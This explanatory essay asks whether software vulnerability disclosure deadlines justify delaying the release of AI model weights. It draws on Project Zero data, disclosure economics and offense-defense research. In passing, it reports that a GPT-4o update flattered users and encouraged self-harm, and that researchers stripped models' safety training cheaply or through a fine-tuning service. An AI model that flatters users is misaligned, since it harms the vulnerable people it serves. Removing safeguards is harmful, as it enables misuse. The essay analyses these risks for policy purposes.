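# Software Disclosure Deadlines as a Precedent for Delaying the Release of AI Model Weights

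## What is a disclosure window, and what is a closed period before weight release?

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a software flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed time. The disclosure window is the time between the private report and publication. Many security researchers set a disclosure deadline in advance to end this window, and they publish the flaw on that date whether or not anyone has fixed it. The best-known deadline is the ninety days that Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for software flaws, gives to the companies it reports to.

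Some AI developers follow an outwardly similar sequence. They first run a new model on their own servers, or give it to selected users, and publish its weights later. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model. The time before the weights are published is a closed period. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares one kind of closed period, in which defenders get the model before everyone else, to the delay that gives a software company time to write a patch.

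The similarity described so far is only between two timetables. Whether experience with disclosure windows supports having a closed period before weight release depends on what people do with the time. The easiest way to see this is to follow one software flaw and one model from beginning to end.

### One flaw, from report to repair

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a system's security policy. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher discovers that a video player mishandles a malformed file, so that anyone who opens the file gives its sender control of the computer. On day 0, she reports the flaw to the vendor, the company that maintains the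 player, and explains how to reproduce it. The vendor's engineers verify the flaw, rank her report against the others waiting, and then write and test a patch.

During this time, the players on people's computers remain open to attack, and their safety depends on how few people know about the flaw. Someone who knows may leak it, which CERT/CC considers more likely the longer it is kept secret and the more parties share the secret. An outsider may also find the flaw independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. A flaw that attackers can use before the vendor has issued a fix is called a zero-day.

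Under Project Zero's rule, if the vendor issues its patch on day 70, the researcher waits until day 100 to publish the technical details, so that users have thirty days to install the patch. If the vendor issues no patch, she publishes on day 90.

A patch protects a computer only after someone installs it. CERT/CC assigns this step to a separate role, the deployer, who may be a hospital's IT department or the owner of a laptop. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming available and its installation on the affected systems. Attackers study patches to learn what they repair, and Project Zero has seen them work out the full details quickly even when neither the vendor nor the finder had published them. A computer still unpatched the day after a fix is released may therefore be at greater risk than it was the day before. The gap nearly disappears when the vendor also runs the software,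 as a cloud company does, because updating its own servers gives every customer the repaired version.

CERT/CC describes the purpose of the disclosure process as reducing the adversary's advantage while someone deals with the flaw. Announcing a flaw without a remedy can give attackers that advantage. During the disclosure window, the finder therefore keeps quiet, at some risk to users, because a known party is using the time to produce a known kind of repair.

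### One model, from hosted access to open weights

The Chinese company Moonshot AI kept the weights of its language model Kimi K3 closed for a period before releasing them. According to Commey, Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July.

Hosted access is use of a model on its provider's servers. Users type into a chat application, or their own programs send requests through an interface (an API), and they receive only the model's answers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. K3 has had open weights since 27 July, which means that anyone can download the weights, run them on their own or rented machines, and modify them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that most developers who publish weights keep the training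 code and data to themselves, so open weights fall short of open source in the strict sense. Serving and fine-tuning a very large model also takes substantial computing power and skill, so not everyone who downloads one can use it. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

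K3's closed period before weight release lasted eleven days. The term covers any such interval, whatever the developer's motive. If the developer uses the interval to give selected defenders early access to the model so they can repair their systems, it is a defender-first window. A staged release widens access in steps, by model size, user group or form of access, as OpenAI's release of GPT-2 did in 2019.

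While a provider hosts a model, users can reach the weights only through the provider, which can check who its customers are and watch for patterns of abuse. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude, Anthropic's model, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could ban the accounts because it hosts the model, as CBS News explained in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). The provider can also refuse particular requests, using filters outside the model that inspect inputs and outputs and that users cannot turn off.

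Most importantly, a company that hosts its model can undo a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode to show what a host can do that a publisher of weights cannot. The reversal worked because OpenAI ran the copies of the model itself, as a cloud company does when it patches its own software.

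This control is limited. Users do get around a host's filters. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning service, an experiment that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists alongside similar work on open models. The weights may be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. The provider also cannot control what others build. An outsider who cannot get the withheld model may still get a substitute, meaning a different, stolen or copied model with comparable capabilities.

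Once the weights are published, the provider no longer stands between the user and the model. It can ship its filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call them trivial for the user to disable. Refusals trained into the model itself are not much harder to remove. In one result collected in *MAIAM*, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. The developer will not normally learn that anyone has done so. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the open-model developer Z.AI, accept that after release a developer cannot detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source.

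*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) borrows from Kapoor and colleagues a list of five properties that set downloadable models apart: broader access, deeper customisation, the ability to adapt and run them locally, the inability to rescind access, and the inability to monitor use. Releasing weights has considerable benefits. A hospital can process records without sending them to a third party, and researchers can study the inside of a model that they could never afford to train. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models and has no commercial reason to praise open ones, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a statement of July 2026. But both the benefits and the loss of control arise because users hold the weights. A developer can't give users that freedom and keep its controls, but it can choose when to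 release the weights.

### Why a corrected version does not replace the old one

The choice of release date matters because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but nobody can close it again once its weights are released.

Casper and colleagues contrast GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. When they wrote, users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of such models. If OpenAI found a serious fault in it and published a corrected version, people who downloaded the model after that could get the corrected one. Hugging Face could also take down the old files, which would hinder casual users. But copies on private disks or uploaded elsewhere would remain, and they would keep working without any contact with OpenAI.

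People also fine-tune open models and pass the results on, often across several countries, and a correction to the original model does not change these versions. Casper and colleagues report that there are now thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards.

A software vendor cannot make anyone install a patch either, but the flaw in the video player endangers the computer's owner, who therefore has a reason to install the patch, however late. Some faults in models are similar. A company that has built a product on an open model with a hidden weakness would want a better version. Tse and colleagues warn that updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, which is very close to an ordinary patch gap.

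Now suppose the fault is a capability, such as skill at breaking into hospital networks. The hospital wants the fix but cannot apply it to a copy held by an extortionist. The extortionist has no reason to switch to a new version that lacks the capability or refuses more firmly, so the gap never closes for that copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that nobody can rely on prevention alone once weights are public, and lists tools for tracing harmful models in circulation among its research priorities.

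### What could anyone repair in the meantime?

A disclosure window gives a vendor time to repair a product, and everyone involved knows which vendor and which product. When a developer holds back weights for a closed period, whether eleven days or six months, it is much less clear what is being repaired or who is repairing it. The time could be used to fix the model, to secure the systems that people could attack with it, or to improve the developer's knowledge of the risk. Discussions of delay tend not to distinguish these purposes, although a wait that is long enough for one may be useless for another.

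The most obvious thing to fix during a closed period is the model, because it is what the developer is withholding. Casper and colleagues argue for staged deployment because a developer that widens access gradually can watch for unexpected uses and adjust its safeguards before releasing the weights. This resembles a vendor working on a patch, except that a dangerous capability is often not a defect. A model that finds security holes for a program's maintainer will also find them for an intruder, and Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can keep offensive hacking out of a model without also losing its use for defence. If the developer leaves the capability in and trains the model to refuse, a determined user can undo that training.

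A closed period may allow real repairs to the systems at risk. If maintainers of browsers and operating systems get the model early, they can use it to find and patch flaws in their own software, and those patches remain after the weights are published. The closed period then serves indirectly as a disclosure window for many vendors and many flaws at once. As with an ordinary disclosure window, someone still has to install the patches. According to Commey, selected defenders gain an exclusive head start only if their protection is in place before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the weights become public. Other dangers require defenses outside software. Against a model that helps to make pathogens, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists measures such as screening DNA orders and stockpiling medical countermeasures, which a software update can't deliver.

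The developer's knowledge is the least like a patch, because improving it changes neither the model nor the world. When a closed period begins, the developer may not know how easily users can strip the safeguards or what people will try to do with the model. It also cannot be sure of the model's marginal risk, which is the danger that release would add to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Testing and observation during the closed period can reduce these uncertainties. This is useful because of an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues describe: a developer that waits can still publish if it finds nothing alarming, but it cannot take back a model it has already published. Learning more does not reduce the risk, however, if the developer will publish on the scheduled day whatever it finds.

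## Why did software security adopt fixed deadlines, and do they work?

Researchers who set disclosure deadlines risk publishing a flaw before it is fixed. They accept that risk because vendors who could choose the date themselves often took six months or more to release a fix.

### From secrecy to a deadline

In the early 1990s, CERT/CC and most vendors kept a flaw secret until the vendor had fixed it, to avoid alerting attackers. But a vendor loses little from a flaw the public doesn't know about, and attackers may already know about it. Researchers who distrusted this arrangement began posting full details immediately on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993. Attackers could read these lists too, but users could at least switch off the affected program, and the vendor had to answer to its customers.

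Coordinated disclosure was a compromise in which researchers reported a flaw to the vendor, the vendor repaired it, and publication came last. It didn't settle who decides when the vendor has had enough time. In 2000, CERT/CC settled this for its own cases by announcing that it would publish forty-five days after a report, whether or not a patch existed. Elsewhere, the vendor often still decided. Google's researchers worked under that arrangement for more than a decade before Project Zero existed, and Project Zero recalls that many fixes took over six months and some never came.

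Project Zero argues for a deadline because attackers may discover a flaw independently before the vendor fixes it. The team has growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the same flaws that defensive researchers report, so delay puts users at risk. If only the finder and the vendor knew of a flaw, the vendor could take its time repairing it.

Publishing a flaw that is still unpatched at the deadline also carries a risk, which Project Zero considers small. It usually publishes only one of the several flaws an attacker must chain together, and turning its report into a reliable attack takes substantial further work. A group able to do that work could generally find flaws of its own. The patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline. Project Zero argues that the faster patching of every flaw it reports outweighs this risk. The argument was reasonable when writing an exploit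 (the code that turns a flaw into an attack) took scarce skill and weeks of effort, and it depends on that remaining true.

The main deadlines differ in length partly because they cover different work. CERT/CC's forty-five days and Project Zero's ninety are both meant for writing a patch, but Project Zero allows up to thirty more days for users to install it. Project Zero also delays disclosure if the vendor commits to releasing a patch within fourteen days after the deadline. It introduced this extension after one vendor's monthly update was scheduled for two days after a deadline. If attackers are already using the flaw, Project Zero gives the vendor seven days. The Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint surveying the use of AI in finding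 and fixing flaws.

Linux distributors learn of flaws before the public does through private mailing lists, which set a much shorter deadline than vendors get. Greg Dahlman (2026), in a post to the public security list oss-security, gives the maximum as fourteen days, whether or not anyone is exploiting the flaw. Distributors mostly package software that other people write, so they need time to prepare and test updates more than to develop fixes. A secret is also harder to keep when many companies share it. Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

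### One entry on Project Zero's tracker

On 30 October 2026, Project Zero reported a flaw in macOS Frameworks, shared code that Mac programs use. Project Zero's public tracker lists the flaw as PZ-579865125, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

The publication date depends on Apple's response. If Apple ships a fix on 14 December, Project Zero will publish the details on 13 January, before the original deadline. If it ships on 28 January, the details come out on 27 February. If Apple misses the deadline but commits to a fix by 11 February, Project Zero still publishes on 27 February, because the grace period overlaps with the thirty days for installation, so users get less time to install the fix. Without a fix or a commitment, Project Zero publishes on 28 January. If Apple says it will not fix the flaw, Project Zero publishes immediately, because it then treats the report as an ordinary bug.

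Until July 2025, outsiders would not have known that such a report existed. Tim Willis of Project Zero then announced a trial called Reporting Transparency. The team now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, and the dates of the report and the deadline within about a week of making a report. It still withholds the technical details.

The trial addresses a part of the patch gap that users rarely see. A company that designs a graphics chip may fix its driver promptly, but phone owners don't get the fix until the phone maker includes it in an update. Willis calls this delay the upstream patch gap. When the tracker shows that someone has reported a flaw in a supplier's driver, the phone maker can start asking for the patch.

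Willis does not expect the notices to help attackers, since everyone knows that complex software has flaws. That is probably right for a single entry, but several entries together can show a reader of the tracker where flaws are turning up. For example, Project Zero filed nine reports with Apple on 30 October, and eight were about image handling. That hint is more useful to someone who can search the code cheaply with AI.

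The tracker also records when the first user's device is known to have received a fix. For a Windows flaw reported on 5 October 2026, that was 13 October, the day Microsoft issued the patch. For most other repaired flaws, the date is listed as "Unknown". When Project Zero updated the page on 3 November, six reports had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five of the six concerned Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products, and the oldest had been overdue for more than four months.

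### Why a deadline can beat both secrecy and instant publication

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the dispute with two players. A social planner, such as CERT/CC, decides how long to protect the vendor from publication. The vendor sees that decision, then chooses when to release its patch. The planner considers everyone's costs, while the vendor bears only part of its users' losses, through lost sales or a damaged reputation.

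A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Patching quickly is expensive because the vendor must pull engineers off other work. Suppose a patch on day *t* costs the vendor $8.1 million divided by *t*, or $45,000 on day 180 and $90,000 on day 90. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know of it cost users $1,000 a day. If it becomes public before it is patched, the damage rises to $9,000 a day. The vendor bears a quarter of these losses.

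Suppose first that nobody publishes the flaw. Each day of delay saves the vendor some development cost, but the saving shrinks over time. The flaw causes $1,000 of damage a day, and the vendor bears a quarter of it, so the vendor patches on day 180, when another day of delay would save it only about $250. For society as a whole, the best time to patch is day 90, when another day of delay would save $1,000. The vendor is three months late because other people bear most of the harm, not because it is malicious or incompetent.

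Now the planner announces that it will publish on day 90. Patching a day later than that would still save the vendor about $1,000 in development, but its share of that day's damage would be $2,250, so the vendor patches on day 90. It has no reason to patch earlier, because until then its share of the damage is only $250 a day.

Publishing on day 0 also pressures the vendor into patching on day 60, but its users face the higher rate of attack for all sixty days. A thirty-day deadline does not help much, because meeting it would cost the vendor more than missing it. The vendor lets the date pass and again patches on day 60.

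| When the planner publishes | Patch released | Vendor's cost | Users' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the patch | Day 180 | $45,000 | $180,000 | $225,000 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| Day 30 | Day 60 | $135,000 | $300,000 | $435,000 |
| Day 0 | Day 60 | $135,000 | $540,000 | $675,000 |

The best deadline is therefore the shortest one that the vendor will still choose to meet, because the threat of publication then prompts a patch without having to be carried out. Arora and colleagues similarly conclude that a vendor left to itself patches later than is best for society, and that the planner should shorten the protected period to speed up the patch. They also consider the objection that rushed patches are worse, and find that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for instance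 by switching off a feature, the planner can set a stricter deadline.

This argument depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the vendor can patch faster by spending more, which is true of Apple but much less true of a volunteer who maintains a small program in the evenings. The second is that publishing the flaw makes matters noticeably worse. If attackers can find the flaw just as easily while it is secret, publishing it does no extra damage, and the threat of publication gives the vendor no reason to hurry.

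### Do vendors patch sooner?

The most direct test is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006). It combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a site that collected published flaws, to compare how quickly vendors patched with and without disclosure. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that had not gone through CERT/CC, perhaps because they communicated less well with other finders. A revised version appeared in 2010 as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

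The effect is large, but the data describe the software industry of 2001 to 2003, according to the blog Shape of Code (2016), which re-examined them. Nobody assigned flaws to disclosure at random, so the published ones may have differed from the secret ones in ways that also affected patching. The study also measures what vendors do after a flaw is public, whereas a deadline is supposed to make them act earlier because they expect publication. The 29 days are therefore indirect evidence that deadlines work.

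By Project Zero's own count, vendors usually fix flaws before its deadline. From February 2015, when the team introduced the grace period, to July 2025, 1,927 flaws fell under the ninety-day rule. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within ninety days and another 238 within the grace period, so 96.9% met the extended deadline. The team published the other 60 without a patch. It has granted exceptions in only ten of 2,103 cases. One vendor's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

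These figures have no comparison group, and Project Zero deals largely with big companies that have the resources to respond to Google. Project Zero also understands that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without deadlines, so part of the improvement may come from vendors fixing its flaws sooner and other people's later. Project Zero responds that more researchers should set deadlines, which would force vendors to rank flaws by seriousness and hire enough people to fix them. That may be true, but Project Zero's own success rate can't show that wider use of deadlines would have this effect.

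Other evidence suggests that deadlines do affect vendors' schedules. Vendors seem to take roughly as long as the finder allows, much as the model predicts. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which sets a limit of 120 days. Among the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Under Project Zero's shorter limit, vendors fixed about 85% of flaws within 90 days. The two groups report different flaws to a different mix of vendors, so the comparison is rough.

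Outside these programmes, many fixes come only after publication. Alfadel and colleagues studied 1,396 reports of flaws in Python packages and found that maintainers had fixed 40.86% only after the flaw was public. Li and colleagues found that 26.4% of about 3,000 flaws were still unpatched thirty days after disclosure. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and examines 94 open-source flaws whose first trace in the project's records came at least a year before the official public entry. Six of these were patched after disclosure, with a median delay of 63 days.

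Most flaws in the sample, though, were patched quickly. The median time to a patch was nine days, while the median time to public disclosure was 619. Often nobody had reported the flaw to the national database, or developers had misjudged its seriousness. Some projects no longer had an active maintainer. Because the sample contains only unusually slow cases, it is weak evidence of how common such delays are. It does show a limit of deadlines, since threatening to publish can hurry a vendor that has put off a repair but cannot provide a maintainer for a project without one.

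### When other people can find the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret for ninety days protects users only if few others find it in that time. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 estimate by Ablon and Bogart, of the research institute RAND, that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At a constant rate, that is about 1.4% over ninety days, which is low enough that a finder can reasonably give the vendor a few months to fix the flaw.

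By 2026 those odds had probably worsened. From January to October, organisations published 89,749 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The entries that named a finder credited 10,326 different people or teams, up from 3,987, and 70% of the credits went to finders new to the catalogue. Few entries record the tool the finder used, so Lbath and colleagues cannot say how much of this growth is due to AI. Whatever the cause, having more people searching makes it more likely that several will find the same flaw. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, the language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy had ended.

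Jeremy Stanley had raised the problem on the oss-security list in April, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). The open-source projects he works on were receiving a flood of reports from people using large language models to find flaws. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could find these flaws just as easily, and to stop handling the reports under embargo (secrecy during the disclosure window). He also worried that companies train their models on users' conversations, so a model may reveal a secret flaw to other users after a maintainer asks it for help.

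In the reply where he gave the fourteen-day limit, Dahlman thought the worry about training was premature, because companies take far longer than fourteen days to train a new model, and probably longer than ninety. On the main point, he asked how much the discovery had cost. Almost anyone could find a flaw that someone had found with a small free model on a desktop computer, but far fewer could find one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing. He added that ending the embargo turns each report into an emergency without helping to get a fix written, and that maintainers who keep dropping their work for emergencies fix fewer flaws overall.

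Lucas Holt (2026), who maintains a small operating system called MidnightBSD, pointed out that even when somebody could find a flaw, nobody may be looking for it. Large, popular projects attract many searchers, but small ones may attract none. He wanted a few days to patch a flaw before it is published, rather than ninety, because a hobbyist with a day job cannot patch anything during working hours, and even a fix written by AI needs testing. He suggested that anyone who finds a flaw with AI and intends to publish it at once should at least use the same AI to write a patch.

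Dahlman and Holt are more convincing as a general rule, since Stanley's conclusion holds only for flaws that are both easy to find and worth looking for. But he may well be right about flaws in popular programs that a free model can find. The Linux kernel's developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as already public.

Rediscovery shortens the best deadline, but it also weakens the threat of publication that pushes vendors to meet it. In the invented example above, suppose more attackers find the secret flaw, so that the daily damage before publication rises from $1,000 to $4,000. Society would now like the patch on day 45. But a forty-five-day deadline would fail, because missing it would still save the vendor more than its share of the extra damage from publication. The vendor would patch on day 60, so sixty days is the best deadline that the planner can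 enforce. Getting the patch on day 45 would take something else, such as money for maintainers or a patch attached to the report.

So far, the time vendors take to fix a flaw has barely changed. The median in the Zero Day Initiative's most recent quarter was 148 days, above its limit, but that figure is based on 28 fixed cases from six weeks. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days during 2026, compared with 50 days in 2020 to 2023. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days.

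Those medians exclude flaws that haven't been fixed. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of the flaws reported by programmes that send reports in bulk, and 58% to 94% where the finders selected and prepared their reports. The lowest rate was for reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, who had fixed 165 of 3,216 by November 2026. Some of those reports were recent, and the programmes differ in many other ways. But one of the bulk senders, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel, predates language models, and maintainers fixed only 26% of its reports within ninety days. Thousands of reports were hard to handle before AI, and giving each one a deadline does little to help.

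### Are attackers getting faster?

Two security companies seem to disagree about whether attacks now come sooner. Mandiant, which belongs to Google, measures the average time from a patch to the first attack it observes. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. In 2025, the first attack came an estimated 7 days before the patch, on average. VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, finds that the share of flaws attacked on or before the day they were disclosed has stayed flat. Lbath and colleagues report both findings.

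Both figures can be right, because one is an average and the other is a share. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, seven of them five days after the patch and three of them five days before it. On average, exploitation begins two days after the patch. If the three early attacks come thirty-five days before the patch the next year and nothing else changes, the average moves to seven days before the patch, but the share attacked before the patch is still 30%. The companies also count from different events, one from the patch and the other from disclosure, and they observe different sets of attacks.

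Lbath and colleagues made their own count from the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Among flaws added within ninety days of their public record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Between 24% and 30% were listed on or before the day of the record, with no trend over those years. This is consistent with VulnCheck's findings. The steepest fall in Mandiant's figures, from 63 days to 5, also came before language models were finding flaws in real software. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that AI has already made attacks come sooner in general, although attackers may be using it in ways that these catalogues miss.

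Mandiant's number still matters for deadlines because, when attackers are already exploiting a flaw that has no patch, keeping the flaw secret leaves the victims uninformed without hiding it from those attackers. Google set its seven-day limit for this situation.

The danger is easier to demonstrate after a patch is released. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, started from public patches and wrote working exploits for browser engines within hours. In another, GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, developed attacks against six releases of the Firefox browser using only what was public when each release came out. These are laboratory results, and public exploit code did not appear any sooner in 2026 than in earlier years. But the experiments weaken Project Zero's assurance that its reports are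 hard to turn into attacks. They also suggest that users gain less from Project Zero withholding the details for thirty days after a fix, since attackers may be able to work from the patch alone.

Users install patches slowly. In large organisations, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws known to be under attack in 2025. Automatic updates help. In one study of 8.4 million vulnerable computers, silent updates reached half of them in 27 days, compared with 41 days when users had to act. Even 27 days is a long time if an attacker needs only hours, and a stricter deadline for the vendor would not shorten that delay.

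## Which parts of the comparison hold, and which fail?

AI developers borrowed ideas from software security years before language models began finding software flaws. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the text generator GPT-2 but held back the weights of its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics also drew on that field to argue that OpenAI should publish the weights.

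### The case for releasing Grover

The fullest version of the critics' argument came with Grover, a model that a University of Washington team built in 2019 to write fake news. Grover can take a headline about a link between vaccines and autism and write the rest of the article. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman et al., 2019) justified building it as threat modelling, which in computer security means working out what attackers could do in order to prepare for it.

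"Defending Against Neural Fake News" tested how well several models could tell human-written articles from those generated by Grover, a language model, after training on 5,000 of Grover's articles. The detector built on Grover itself was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best detector built on another model. The paper concludes that keeping such generators private would leave the public with little defence against people who built their own.

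Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for openness in *Why We Released Grover*, an essay in The Gradient: existing generators were too weak to do much damage, a serious adversary could train a bigger one (the largest Grover had cost about $35,000), and researchers could not properly study attacks and defences without the weights. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compared the release of its own text generator to information security research, where defenders need access to the tools of attack. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling reproduced GPT-2 for about $50,000 of cloud computing. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted to show that withholding the model could not work.

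Two of Zellers's reasons are in tension, because if serious adversaries will train something bigger than Grover, defenders will be using a smaller model to catch a larger one. In the team's own tests on articles by the largest Grover, a detector built on the next size down was right 79.5% of the time, and one built on the smallest was right 71.3% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. The paper still calls Grover effective against much larger generators, but a platform that relied on such a detector would wrongly flag many real articles.

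### What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) responded to both OpenAI and its critics. They accepted that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, but argued that this depends on features of software that other fields may lack. They also argued that AI researchers had applied the conclusion to AI without checking whether those features were present. Their framework compares how much a publication increases attackers' ability to do harm with how much it increases defenders' ability to prevent it.

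How much attackers gain from a publication depends partly on whether they would have acquired the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. The gain also depends on whether attackers can use what they read. People who cannot apply the research gain nothing, and those who could have done it themselves gain little, so most of the benefit goes to people in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Scientific insights are most useful to skilled groups, code to less skilled ones, and weights to anyone who could not afford to train the model.

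Easy replication is a weak argument for releasing a model's weights. A government could have built its own Grover for $35,000, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a release only by what the most capable attackers could do. Many other attackers lack the money or skill to build such a model, and they need much less of either if the weights are published.

Defenders' gains depend on the same two factors and on three more: how many people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to distribute. All of these favor defenders in software, where a vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Disclosure helps defenders much less in nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

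Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to fall nearer the bad end, because it automates things people do and so tends to exploit social habits. In one case they discuss, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to change. A detector might help, but it would have to listen to private calls and would sometimes flag real callers as fake. Attackers can also train their systems to evade it. The Grover team found that articles that had slipped past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector could learn from many new examples.

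Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only security, not the scientific and economic benefits of openness. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) later applied their conclusion to the release of models, also tentatively. Tse and colleagues cite work that still makes the case for openness, arguing that people find bias and security flaws sooner, and developers patch them sooner, when the weights are public. That may well be true of defects in a model, but Shevlane and Dafoe were asking about the harm people can do with a model that works.

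### The two practices side by side

The table applies these considerations to a flaw under a disclosure deadline and a model in a closed period.

| | Software flaw | Model weights | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is secret | Where the flaw is and how to trigger it | The weights, though often not what the model can do | In part |
| Who can repair it | The vendor | For a dangerous capability, only the owners of whatever it threatens | Only if those owners have a fix |
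| Whom the clock presses | The vendor | The developer that set it, and perhaps outside defenders | Mostly not |
| What publication adds for attackers | Help against one product until users patch it | A tool for many targets, with no provider watching | Weakly |
| How others may obtain the same thing | Rediscovery, leaks or study of the patch | Their own training, theft, copying or a rival's release | Yes, but no patch ends the danger |
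| What happens at expiry | The finder publishes, whether or not a fix exists | The developer publishes if it still wants to | Mostly not |

A vulnerability report describes a weakness in somebody else's product, which an attacker still has to turn into an exploit, whereas weights are closer to a finished tool. Secrecy also affects defenders differently. A vendor's patch protects users even if they never learn about the flaw, but a withheld model doesn't protect a small software project unless somebody with access uses it on the project's behalf. This is why Commey warns that withholding can delay defenders more than the well-resourced adversaries it is aimed at, who have other ways to get a comparable model.

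When a model has a dangerous capability, whoever owns what it threatens has to make the repair, and that may be a browser maker with a security team or the public at large. Disclosure arrangements are immature even for flaws in the models themselves. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting AI flaws, notes that existing disclosure infrastructure has no precedent for many cases specific to machine learning.

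A published software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as more users install the patch. Published model weights become less useful to them only as defences improve, and attackers can use the weights against targets that did not exist at release. How much an attacker gains from the weights depends on what they already had. Someone already misusing the hosted version gains mainly freedom from its filters and from the risk of a ban, whereas someone with no comparable model gains the whole capability.

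The closest match is between rediscovery and substitutes, which Commey's model treats as equivalent. But substitutes probably arrive much faster. RAND estimates that others rediscover only a small share of secret flaws in a year, while *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones in a few months. A single patch also makes every rediscovery of a flaw worthless, and nothing comparable happens to substitutes. But a substitute may be only partly as good as the original, whereas a rediscovered flaw is the same flaw. Commey points out that a model may match another at finding flaws without matching it at carrying out an intrusion on its own.

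Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a developer should not excuse a release by pointing to a rival who is about to publish something similar, because every developer could use that excuse. They want researchers to ask instead which decision the whole field should adopt. This is a good rule for setting a norm, but a developer estimating what its own delay will achieve has to count the rival's model, since attackers will use it no matter who released it.

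### Discipline and head start

A disclosure deadline pushes a vendor to make a repair it would otherwise put off, and it gives defenders time to protect themselves before most attackers know about the flaw. Project Zero's timetable separates these two functions fairly clearly, with ninety days to push the vendor and a further thirty to give defenders their head start. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* lists faster patches, more thorough patches and quicker installation by users among the timetable's aims.

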